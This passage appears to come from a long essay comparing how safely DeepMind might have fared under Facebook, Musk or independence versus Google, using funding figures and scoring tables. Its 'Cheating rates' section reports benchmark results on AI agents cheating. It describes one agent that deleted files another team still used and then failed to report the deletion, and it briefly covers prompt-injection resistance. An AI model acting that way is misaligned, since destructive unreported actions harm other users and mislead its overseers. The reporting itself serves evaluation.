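But fear of AI can also make people reckless if they think somebody worse will build it first. In February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of building a true thinking machine was likely to pass 10% within two or three years. He wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he concluded that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", not that everyone should slow down. An owner who believes that AI could end the world, and that he is the right person to prevent it, has a strong reason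 both to hurry and to keep control.

Musk's defenders could reply that this was a reaction to losing DeepMind, and that he would have been calmer if he had owned it. The argument has some merit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Savitt meant it as a criticism, but if he was right, buying DeepMind would have removed much of the pressure. In an email from late 2018, which PC Gamer quotes without the redactions, Musk lamented that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," who would have worked for him if he had owned DeepMind.

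But Google would still have had Google Brain, and Page would still have run Google. Musk has said that Google and DeepMind together had about three-quarters of the world's AI talent (Thier, 2023, *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*). Without DeepMind, Google would have kept much of that talent and had a reason to catch up. Musk would have started ahead, which usually makes it easier to be careful, but he would still have been competing with Page, the person he trusted least.

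Musk's demand for control is harder to blame on Google. Metz and colleagues write that he had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, and that DeepMind was an exception. He had this rule before he heard of DeepMind, so owning the company would have given him the control he normally wanted.

Grok's failures are the least useful evidence of what kind of owner Musk would have been in 2014. They came after he had bought a social network, turned against what he called the "woke-mind virus" and started a chatbot company well behind its rivals. If he had owned DeepMind, he might have done none of this, or he might still have bought Twitter and asked DeepMind for a rebellious chatbot. His conduct in 2023 is a poor guide to the laboratory's first years under him and a somewhat better guide to the years after ChatGPT, when the technology was more dangerous and an owner's conduct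 mattered more. The OpenAI dispute deserves the most weight, because it began only three years after the sale and was about who should control AGI.

The scores below use the same scale as before. Their range is wider than Facebook's because they depend so much on whether Musk's fear would have made him careful or hurried.

| Yardstick | Google, late 2026 | Musk, worst case | Musk, best case | Musk, most likely |
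|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over use | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety research | 6 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Release policy | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Military and surveillance use | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Effect on the pace of the race | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The best case for control depends on Musk actually letting a 16-person board outvote him. Safety research gets only a 4 because DeepMind would have been short of money until about 2020 and Musk would have wanted results he could use in cars. He would have been more willing than Zuckerberg to pay for safety research, but less able to afford it.

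Musk does better than Google on the pace of the AI race, because he would have had little reason to found OpenAI if he had owned DeepMind. The advantage is small, because Altman could have looked for another backer. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build AI first.

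## Judging independence with private investors

In 2014 DeepMind could probably have stayed independent for another two or three years, but it seems unlikely that it could have lasted ten. Its investors could have paid for a small research laboratory, but they would have struggled to fund DeepMind at the size it reached under Google, where it lost about £1.4 billion between 2015 and 2019. Independence would most likely have ended in a later sale or in reliance on one large partner. On average, those outcomes look about as safe as Google's ownership.

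### Paying for research with games

Hodson says Hassabis did not need to sell, partly because he had a plan to fund research by designing games. As a teenager, Hassabis wrote *Theme Park*, which sold 15 million copies, but his own studio, Elixir, did much worse. He founded it in 1998 and spent years on an ambitious political simulation, but the version he released was much smaller than planned and reviewers were unimpressed. Other games flopped, and he closed the studio in 2005.

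Even a hit game would not have paid for DeepMind for long. It lost £54.3 million in 2015, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, and £282 million in 2017. At a generous £10 of profit per copy, DeepMind would have had to sell 5.4 million copies to cover the 2015 loss and 28 million to cover the 2017 loss. Covering a loss like 2017's every year would have meant selling nearly twice as many copies as *Theme Park* each year, though DeepMind's best people had joined to work on AGI.

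DeepMind could also have sold its skills to other companies, but its later earnings are poor evidence of what they would have paid. All of its £40.2 million revenue in 2016 came from other parts of Alphabet, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020, when it still sold only to Google companies. Alphabet was on both sides of these sales and could set whatever price suited it. Some insiders also told Hodson that DeepMind exaggerated its best-known service, cutting the cost of cooling Google's data centres. They said Google had used algorithms for this long before it bought DeepMind.

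### How long the money would have lasted

The remaining option was to stay independent with money from private investors. DeepMind had raised roughly $50 million by the time of the sale. If it had about 75 employees, each costing perhaps $150,000 a year including offices and computers, it was spending around $11 million a year. If that guess is right, the $25 million round of 2013 alone would have lasted more than two years. Hodson was probably right that DeepMind had plenty of cash for the company it was in 2013.

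DeepMind did not have enough money to compete for the best researchers. In the Hinton auction, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu kept bidding after DeepMind had stopped, and the winning bid of $44 million was nearly as much as DeepMind raised in total as an independent company.

Mallaby's account of DeepMind's fundraising is gloomier than Hodson's. *Book review* summarizes him as saying that Hassabis disliked the time fundraising took away from science, and that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI, but had lost interest by late 2012. Thiel's Founders Fund still joined the 2013 round.

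Other investors were also still willing to fund DeepMind. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists shares that the company issued in March, April, June and December 2013, though some may have gone to staff. Phillips, in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*, claims that venture investors had broken promises to fund the company and left it without capital. Phillips names no source for this, and DeepMind had closed its largest round months earlier, so the claim deserves little weight.

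During the talks, Suleyman told Google that DeepMind had billionaires behind it. According to Mallaby, this was a bluff. It was plausible because Thiel, Musk and Li Ka-shing were shareholders, directly or through their funds, but none of them had agreed to fund DeepMind for the next ten years.

DeepMind could plausibly have raised $100 million from private investors in 2014. The best comparison is Vicarious, a Californian start-up that also wanted to build human-level AI, was founded in the same year, 2010, and had early money from Founders Fund too. Vicarious raised $40 million in March 2014 from a group that included Musk and Zuckerberg, and DeepMind had better results and two giants bidding for it. A round of $300 million would have required a patron. Li was the obvious candidate, with a fortune that Forbes put at about $31 billion, but he had so far invested only $13.6 million of it in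 DeepMind.

The table shows how long each sum would have lasted at DeepMind's later spending rates, using the 2014 exchange rate of about $1.65 to the pound.

| Yearly cost | $50 million (all it had raised) | $100 million | $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, estimated: £7 million | 4 years | 9 years | 26 years |
| 2015 loss: £54 million | 7 months | 13 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 2017 staff costs alone: £200 million | 2 months | 4 months | 11 months |
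| 2017 loss: £282 million | 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |

Losses were larger after 2017. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion dollar debt and loses $572 million* gives £470.2 million for 2018, and City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* gives £460.9 million for 2019. BNN Bloomberg also puts the 2017 loss at £302.2 million, and the difference from Hodson's figure is probably tax. Subtracting DeepMind's revenue from the main costs in Quartz leaves a loss of about £106 million for 2016, which brings the total for the five years from 2015 to about £1.4 billion. Google covered much of this with loans and then waived £1.1 billion of the debt, which no bank would have done for an independent company with no customers.

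DeepMind spent so much partly because Google was paying, so independence would have cost less than these figures suggest. An independent DeepMind could have hired fewer people and worked on fewer problems. OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, was already one of DeepMind's main rivals in 2017, when it spent only about $30 million.

DeepMind might also have managed without Google's computers for longer than Hassabis expected. According to its 2016 paper in *Nature*, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 ran on 176 graphics chips and 1,202 ordinary processors. At Amazon's price of about 65 cents an hour per chip, renting the graphics chips for a year would have cost about $1 million. The experiments that led up to AlphaGo must have used far more computing power, but a well-funded start-up could have afforded a system of this size.

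Salaries would have become a problem sooner. DeepMind's payroll was £44.3 million in 2015. In 2016 staff and related expenses came to £104.7 million, while the fee for its buildings and computer systems was £41.1 million. (Together these are about $190 million, so the figure of $250 million, excluding computers, that Karpathy gave OpenAI for that year was probably too high.) By 2017 DeepMind had around 700 employees, according to Business Insider, so its £200 million of staff costs averaged about £286,000 per employee. Researchers earned about £60,000 in 2013. The later figure also includes pensions and travel, but pay had clearly risen several times over.

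Staying small would not have protected DeepMind from this. Facebook was already trying to hire its researchers in 2013, and Google would have done the same if DeepMind had refused to sell. Even OpenAI had to pay Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filings. DeepMind could have offered shares instead of cash, but people who accept shares usually hope to sell them one day, so the staff would also have had an interest in a sale.

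### What Thiel wanted from AI

Founders Fund was the largest outside shareholder, with 27.4% of DeepMind at the time of the sale, according to figures in Pulse. Hassabis owned 20.9%, Suleyman 5.3%, Legg 4.5% and Musk 3.1%. The three founders together owned 30.7%, so the headline claim that Thiel's fund owned more than they did is wrong. Still, if DeepMind had stayed independent, Thiel's views would have mattered almost as much as theirs.

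Thiel has never worried much that AI would arrive too soon. At a conference in 2009, he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, when machines begin to improve themselves rapidly, would take too long to come. He thought the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. In *Zero to One*, his 2014 book about start-ups, he called replacement by computers a worry for the 22nd century.

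Thiel's later statements are even less compatible with the founders' conditions. In a 2019 article for the New York Times, he called AI a military technology and attacked Google for opening an AI laboratory in China while giving up its Pentagon contract. He had also co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies and intelligence agencies. In a 2025 interview with the same newspaper, he compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s and still seemed more afraid of stagnation than of AI. In lectures that autumn, he argued that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky, who had introduced him to Hassabis, as an example.

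Thiel's most recent moves in AI have been trades. *Peter Thiel dumped Nvidia and invested $45 million into Microsoft and Apple* (Bove, 2026) reports that his hedge fund sold all its shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on, in the third quarter of 2025. The sale was a judgement about prices that he could have made whatever he thought of AI's dangers, but it resembles his loss of interest in DeepMind in 2012. A project that gets more expensive every year can't safely rely on an investor who leaves when others arrive.

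### Whether investors could have forced a sale

A venture fund usually has about ten years to invest its clients' money and return it. It can wait several years for a good company to grow, but it eventually needs someone to buy its shares. Investors' contracts commonly include a drag-along right, which lets a specified majority of shareholders accept an offer and make the rest sell too. Investors can often also veto new share issues. DeepMind's agreement with its shareholders is not public, so it is unclear which of these rights its investors had.

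A DeepMind spokesperson told the reporters that the founders "always held a board majority", with Nosek representing Founders Fund. But the founders held only 30.7% of the shares. Under British company law, shareholders with more than half of the votes can normally remove a director, and those with 75% can rewrite the company's constitution. The founders could therefore block a rewrite, but the other shareholders together could remove them from the board, unless the constitution gave the founders extra votes.

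More funding would have weakened the founders further. Suppose investors had valued DeepMind at $400 million in 2014 and put in $100 million. They would have owned a fifth of the enlarged company, and the founders' share would have fallen to 24.6%, just too little to block a change to the company's constitution. A second round of $300 million at a valuation of $1 billion would have cut the founders' share to 18.9%. A second class of shares with extra votes would have solved this, as it had for Zuckerberg, but the founders would have been asking for it when they had no revenue and badly needed the money.

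There is little sign that anyone was pushing DeepMind's founders out in 2013. Founders Fund liked to point out that it had never removed a founder, and Nosek tried to help Musk stop the sale to Google. But the fund would have had less reason to be patient a few years later. If it had turned down the roughly $178 million its stake was worth at Google's price, and DeepMind had then run short of money, the fund could have forced a sale by refusing to invest again, without using any legal right.

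### The $5 billion plan to leave Google

Between 2016 and 2018, alongside Project Mario, DeepMind's founders worked on a plan to leave Google with $5 billion in pledges from outside backers. According to Mallaby, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion. Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, refused.

Hoffman's promise was extraordinary, since Forbes put his whole fortune at only a few billion dollars. It is also surprising that Hassabis wanted his money, because Hoffman had attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX in 2015 and then backed OpenAI. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis felt Hoffman and Musk had double-crossed him. Hassabis went back to Hoffman anyway, which suggests that few people were both rich enough to fund an independent laboratory and interested in doing it.

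The new DeepMind was to be a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it closes with debts. Because there are no shares, no investor could force a sale or take over by buying out the others. This was the strongest protection the founders considered for themselves. But backers could not profit from a rise in the company's value, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have been close to a gift.

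At DeepMind's 2018 rate of loss, $5 billion would have lasted about eight years, which might have been long enough for AI companies to become able to earn serious revenue. However, the founders also needed Google's consent, because Google owned DeepMind and everything it had invented, and in the end they stayed.

The plan is fairly strong evidence that the founders could not have done the same thing in 2014. By 2017 they had AlphaGo, a world-famous laboratory and several hundred researchers, and they still had to rely on a few billionaires. Three years earlier they had a program that played Atari games. They would have needed much less money in 2014, but Hoffman's promise came only after DeepMind had produced the results that Google paid for.

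### OpenAI and Anthropic

*Book review* argues that independence was possible but hard, because OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money. This is the best argument for independence, but it is weaker than it looks for 2014 because both companies' funding was connected to DeepMind's sale. Musk paid for much of OpenAI's early work because Google owned DeepMind. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and by the time they started fundraising in 2021, investors had seen what large language models could do.

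OpenAI ran on donations for a little over three years. After Musk left in 2018, it created a company that could take investment but limited how much investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and the nonprofit's board kept legal control. Dario Amodei, who led work on the language model GPT-3, thought the deal made OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers tried to get the board to push out Altman, and that they left to found Anthropic when they failed.

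In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. On paper the board was what DeepMind's founders had wanted from an ethics board, a group that did not answer to investors and could overrule the person in charge. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares worthless. Altman was back after five days, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone.

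One reading of the crisis is that the board handled the firing badly, explained almost nothing, and might have won if it had prepared better. Another is that no board can overrule a popular chief executive when the staff's savings and the investors' billions depend on him. Both seem partly right. The second matters more for DeepMind because its researchers were unusually loyal to Hassabis. Their loyalty would have helped him as much against anyone who thought he was being reckless as against investors who wanted a sale.

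Anthropic has come closest to what DeepMind's founders wanted. Jaan Tallinn, who had owned about 1% of DeepMind, led its first round of $124 million in 2021. A safety-minded investor could therefore lead a round of the size DeepMind had needed, but seven years too late for DeepMind. Most of the next round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, and the exchange's bankruptcy managers later sold the shares to other investors. Amazon committed $4 billion and Google $2 billion in 2023, so even the most successful independent laboratory came to rely partly on the company that had bought DeepMind. By early 2025 Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court documents that the New York Times obtained.

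Anthropic's founders have kept control anyway. Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public describes two safeguards. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that vote if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust has no end date, but Anthropic can amend its powers.

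Under this structure, public investors could own most of Anthropic and still be unable to force a sale. DeepMind's founders could have asked for something similar in 2014, since lawyers already knew how to write such shares. But Anthropic could insist on it because investors were competing to get in. The structure is also much better at keeping outsiders from taking over than at restraining the founders. Only the trust might restrain them, and it has not yet been tested by a fight like the one at OpenAI.

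### A later sale or lasting control

Most laboratories of DeepMind's generation that initially stayed independent were later sold. Vicarious, the one most like DeepMind, raised about $250 million and was sold to Alphabet in 2022 for a reported $100 million. Element AI, a Montreal company founded in 2016, raised roughly $257 million and was sold for about $230 million in 2020. Neither had results like AlphaGo, so DeepMind would probably have sold for much more.

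There was perhaps a three in four chance that the founders could have raised enough in 2014 to carry on for two years or more. If they had, a rough guess at where DeepMind would have been by 2020 is:

- sold outright to a large technology company: 50%
- still under its founders, but reliant on one large company for money and computers, as OpenAI was on Microsoft: 30%
- much smaller, or broken up because rivals had hired its staff: 15%
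- under its founders and free of any such partner: 5%

A later sale would have had some advantages. After AlphaGo, the founders might have got several billion dollars, and they would have had a few years in which nobody could give them orders. They would probably have got weaker safety conditions, because by 2017 no large technology company still considered AI marginal to its business. But Google did not keep its promises for long, so weaker conditions would have been a smaller loss than they seem.

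Those years would have been safer only if the founders had used them well. Suleyman seems to have proposed the ethics board to protect against a buyer, and no account describes plans for a board that could overrule the founders while they owned the company. An independent DeepMind would also have had to impress investors every year or two. OpenAI was in that position when it released ChatGPT, and according to *Book review* it rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

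On the same ten-point scale, independence compares with Google as follows. The "most likely" column takes account of the chance of a later sale.

| Yardstick | Google, late 2026 | Independent, worst case | Independent, best case | Independent, most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over use | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Safety research | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Release policy | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Military and surveillance use | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
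| Effect on the pace of the race | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

In the best case, DeepMind ends up like Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms when Google accepted them. DeepMind has enough revenue to pay for safety research, and its founders cannot be outvoted. In the worst case, either it runs out of money around 2016 and sells itself to any willing buyer without setting conditions, or Thiel's fund pushes it towards military contracts to cover its costs.

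Independence scores lower than Google on safety research and release policy because both are easier for a company that is not short of money. Axios makes a similar point about the wider race, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for the financial security DeepMind got from its sale. Independence scores slightly better on the pace of the race, since Musk would still have been a shareholder and Page would not have owned the laboratory Musk feared most. That advantage might not have lasted, because Google would have put the money it spent on DeepMind into Google Brain instead, and DeepMind would have had to keep up as a small company in London.

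## Weighing the options against one another

An independent DeepMind scores about the same as DeepMind under Google, and sales to Facebook or Musk score lower. Most of these scores are guesses about what each owner would have done. Outside ratings of Google, Meta and xAI offer a partial check, but they measure the companies in 2026, not the bidders in 2013.

### How outsiders grade the companies today

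The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them, first within each area and then across the six.

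| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Google leads in every area, but part of its grade is due to DeepMind. The experts were comparing a company that has had Hassabis, Legg and their staff since 2014 with two companies that never had them. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, the safety researchers would have gone to Facebook, and the gap would have narrowed or reversed.

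Governance is probably the grade that depends most on the owner and least on the researchers, because it covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Google's grade there is only one step above Meta's. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google could halt a release without its executives' agreement, and they criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI failed in this area, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

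The grades can also change quickly. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Musk's xAI 1.17 and Zuckerberg's Meta 1.10. Seven months later, xAI had half of Meta's score. The scandal over Grok undressing people in photographs fell between the two editions, but xAI had also stopped answering the survey, and the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects worse conduct.

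The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. Its position could count against all three companies, but it is unlikely to explain xAI's low grade in particular, since Musk pledged the institute $10 million in 2015.

The index is also relevant to independence. Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) both began without a corporate owner and scored higher than Google (2.01). xAI and the French company Mistral also began without one but scored lower than Google, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The four average 1.48. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that independence allows better conduct than Google's without reliably producing it.

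### Cheating rates

The index relies heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, instead reports tests of the models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

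Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios and repeated each variant five times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The two Google models are 55 percentage points apart, more than the 43 points between Neon and Grok. Anyone who judged owners by this test would rank Google far above Musk's company or somewhat below it, depending on which Google model they picked.

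Some of the spread among Google's models may come from size and age. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models, and the Gemini 4 models all cheated in less than 20% of runs. The margins of error are also wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But a margin of that size can't explain the difference between 8.0% and 62.8%.

The ranking also changes with the test. Gray Swan measured how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, two Gemini 4 models did best. Fifteen different attacks had a 2.3% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Argon and a 2.5% chance for Gemini 4 Carbon.

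Neither press account gives a cheating rate for a Meta model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes "little propensity" for reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating. Meta drew that conclusion from its own tests of its own model, so it cannot be compared with Gray Swan's percentages.

These results are some evidence about which model to trust with a shared file store, but very little about who should have owned DeepMind. The index is somewhat more useful because it covers how a company governs itself. It fits the view that Facebook would have been moderately worse than Google, and it is less favorable to Musk.

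### How rivals would have reacted

After January 2014 Google owned both DeepMind and Google Brain, probably the two strongest AI laboratories in the world. It had no serious rival and could have taken its time if nobody had responded.

Musk and Altman did respond, as emails from Musk's lawsuit show. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. They announced OpenAI that December, with Sutskever, whom they had hired from Google Brain, as research director.

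OpenAI and DeepMind competed for staff from the start. Around the time of the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

There is also good evidence for the later steps, from Anthropic's founding to Google's "code red" over ChatGPT. But it is a guess that none of this would have happened without the DeepMind sale. Altman's email was about Google, which would have had Google Brain anyway, and Musk was already arguing with Page about AI before the sale.

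If Facebook had bought DeepMind, Google Brain would have faced a strong rival from 2014. Google might then have sped up its AI work, though this is a guess. It sped up when ChatGPT threatened its search business, but a program that played Atari games didn't threaten anything Google sold, so Google might not have reacted for years.

More rivalry could even have slowed the race in one respect. Google Brain's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If Facebook had owned DeepMind and Google had seen it as a threat, Google might have kept the design secret. This is not very likely, because researchers at the time expected to publish and could easily have found another employer if Google had stopped them.

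OpenAI would probably have appeared anyway, because Musk would have had two companies to worry about.

**Musk as owner.** The motive for founding OpenAI is weakest in this case, because Musk would already have had the laboratory he wanted. Altman would still have wanted a counterweight to Google, but he might have offered to help DeepMind instead of starting a new laboratory. Nobody has documented any of this, though it follows fairly naturally from what both men wrote in 2015.

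The effect of **independence** on Musk depends on whom he feared. In 2013 he feared Page, but his later emails were about DeepMind and Hassabis. Independence would have removed the problem if it was Page. If it was Hassabis, a DeepMind that answered only to him might have alarmed Musk even more, although Musk would have owned a little of it and it would have had far less money.

As a rough guess, the chance of something like OpenAI appearing by 2018 would have been 80% with DeepMind at Facebook, 60% with DeepMind independent and 35% with DeepMind under Musk.

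It is also unclear how much OpenAI's absence would have helped. Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open it to the public, so without ChatGPT the rush to release chatbots might have come a year or more later, giving safety researchers more time. But there would probably have been no Anthropic, which has the best grade in the index. Much of the public concern about AI, and most of the laws on the strongest models, also came after ChatGPT, so a quieter race might have been less hurried but also led to less preparation.

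By 2026 a single careful owner could do little about the pace of AI development. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause and that Hassabis has said he would support one, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories, including Meta, have weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The number of competitors seems to matter more than the character of any one of them, which is why the central scores for the race stay close to zero.

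### Scores against Google

The table compares each alternative with Google in late 2026 on a scale from −2 (much less safe) to +2 (much safer), where 0 means about the same. One point equals two points on the ten-point scale used so far, and larger differences are capped at −2 or +2. The low, central and high values are for each owner's worst, most likely and best cases. All of them are judgements, and someone else could reasonably move any of them by half a point.

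| Alternative and yardstick | Low | Central | High | Reason for the central value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | | | | |
| Control over use | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders |
| Safety research | −2 | −1 | 0 | Facebook's losses in 2022 would have put it at risk |
| Release policy | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Zuckerberg was willing to publish his best model |
| Military and surveillance use | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Both companies loosened their limits at about the same time |
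| Effect on the race | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | An earlier rival for Google, but less panic over ChatGPT |
| Total | −5.5 | −2 | +3 | |
| **Musk** | | | | |
| Control over use | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | He demanded control of OpenAI |
| Safety research | −2 | −1 | +1 | He cared about it but had little cash until 2020 |
| Release policy | −2 | −1 | +1 | xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report |
| Military and surveillance use | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | SpaceX needed military customers |
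| Effect on the race | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2 | He had little reason to found OpenAI |
| Total | −6.5 | −2.5 | +6 | |
| **Independence** | | | | |
| Control over use | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2 | The founders could refuse a customer while they were in charge |
| Safety research | −2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | It would have competed with salaries for money |
| Release policy | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Investors would have wanted regular results |
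| Military and surveillance use | −1 | +0.5 | +2 | No cloud business selling to armies |
| Effect on the race | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | Less alarm about Google, but more hurry at DeepMind |
| Total | −5.5 | +0.5 | +7 | |

The low total assumes that everything goes badly, and the high total assumes that everything goes well. These outcomes are more plausible than they seem, because several yardsticks depend on the same events. For example, if Hassabis and Legg had left Facebook in 2018, safety research, release policy and control would all have suffered.

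On the central values, independence scores half a point out of ten higher than Google, a gap small enough to count as a tie. The other two sales score lower, though their high totals suggest that either could have turned out better than Google did.

Musk's penalty here is smaller than the index would suggest. The index puts xAI about twice as far behind Google as Meta is, but Musk is only half a point behind Facebook here because xAI's record is weak evidence of how he would have run DeepMind.

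Independence's high score on military use may be too generous. It is based on the assumption that DeepMind would have behaved like Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticized Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the company's model in one such strike. DeepMind's founders might likewise have been able to refuse contracts without knowing what customers did after signing one.

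### What changes the order

Adding up the five yardsticks treats them as equally important, which few people would accept. The next table shows the central totals under other assumptions, with Google always at 0.

| Assumption | Facebook | Musk | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yardsticks count equally | −2 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Control and military use count double | −2.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Safety research counts double | −3 | −3.5 | 0 |
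| Effect on the race counts double | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Open weights count as a benefit | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Low and high cases get a quarter of the weight each | −1.6 | −1.4 | +0.6 |

Independence is a better option than Google if control, military use and the race together deserve more than half the weight, and a worse one if safety research and release policy do. Someone who mainly fears that a company or government will misuse AI should therefore lean towards independence, while someone more worried that nobody will learn to control it in time should lean towards Google, which could always pay for the research.

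Facebook's score depends more than the others on whether open weights are good for safety. If they are, its score for release policy might rise from −0.5 to +1.5, which would bring Facebook level with Google. Musk would gain half a point, because xAI has published the weights of older Grok models. Independence would lose half a point, because Anthropic keeps its models closed and OpenAI keeps its best ones closed.

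But this probably gives Facebook too much credit, since it might never have published Llama if it had bought DeepMind. Counting only half the gain leaves Facebook at −1. So even a firm believer in open weights has only a modest reason to wish Facebook had won.

The order of Facebook and Musk is the least stable part of the ranking. Musk's central total is lower than Facebook's but his high total is much better, so he overtakes Facebook once the extreme cases are given some weight. He was the bigger gamble, which counts against him for anyone who thinks a very bad outcome with AGI could never be put right, because a good result in one possible world does not make up for a catastrophe in another.

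The date of the comparison also matters. In about 2018, Google was still keeping most of its promises and scored 27 out of 50 on the ten-point yardsticks, compared with 17 now. If most of the danger had come early, Google would look much better. But another owner would probably also have behaved better in those years, because companies gave up less by keeping their promises before AI made much money.

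### The break-even for independence

The central values for independence blend two very different futures, one in which the founders keep control and one in which they have to sell. It is clearer to separate them. Suppose that survival under founder control would have been 1.5 points safer than Google on an average yardstick, and that a forced later sale would have been 1 point less safe. If *p* is the chance of survival, the expected value of independence is

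1.5*p* − (1 − *p*)

This equals zero when 2.5*p* = 1, or *p* = 0.4, so independence was the safer course only if the founders had a better than 40% chance of keeping control.

The earlier guess for 2020 gave a 5% chance that DeepMind would be under its founders with no large partner, and a 30% chance that it would be under its founders but rely on one. The expected value is about −0.1 if both outcomes count as survival (*p* = 0.35), and −0.9 if only full independence does (*p* = 0.05). The result therefore depends heavily on whether a laboratory in OpenAI's position, with Microsoft paying for its computers, still controls itself. The board crisis of 2023 suggests that it does only partly.

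The values are as uncertain as the probability. If survival is worth *G* and a sale means a loss of *L*, the break-even probability is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

| Survival worth | Later sale worth | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −0.5 | 25% |
| +1.5 | −1 | 40% |
| +1 | −1 | 50% |
| +1 | −1.5 | 60% |

A value of −1 seems right if DeepMind had sold in desperation and could set no conditions, but too harsh if it had sold after AlphaGo's victories, with several companies bidding. The buyer would probably have been much like Google, perhaps Google itself.

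A more detailed calculation could use all four outcomes from the earlier guess: +1.5 for full independence, +1 for founders with one large partner, and −0.5 each for a sale and a break-up. This gives 0.075 + 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.075, or +0.05. The scoring table gives +0.1 per yardstick, and the simpler sum gave −0.1. All three results are too close to zero for their signs to be meaningful.

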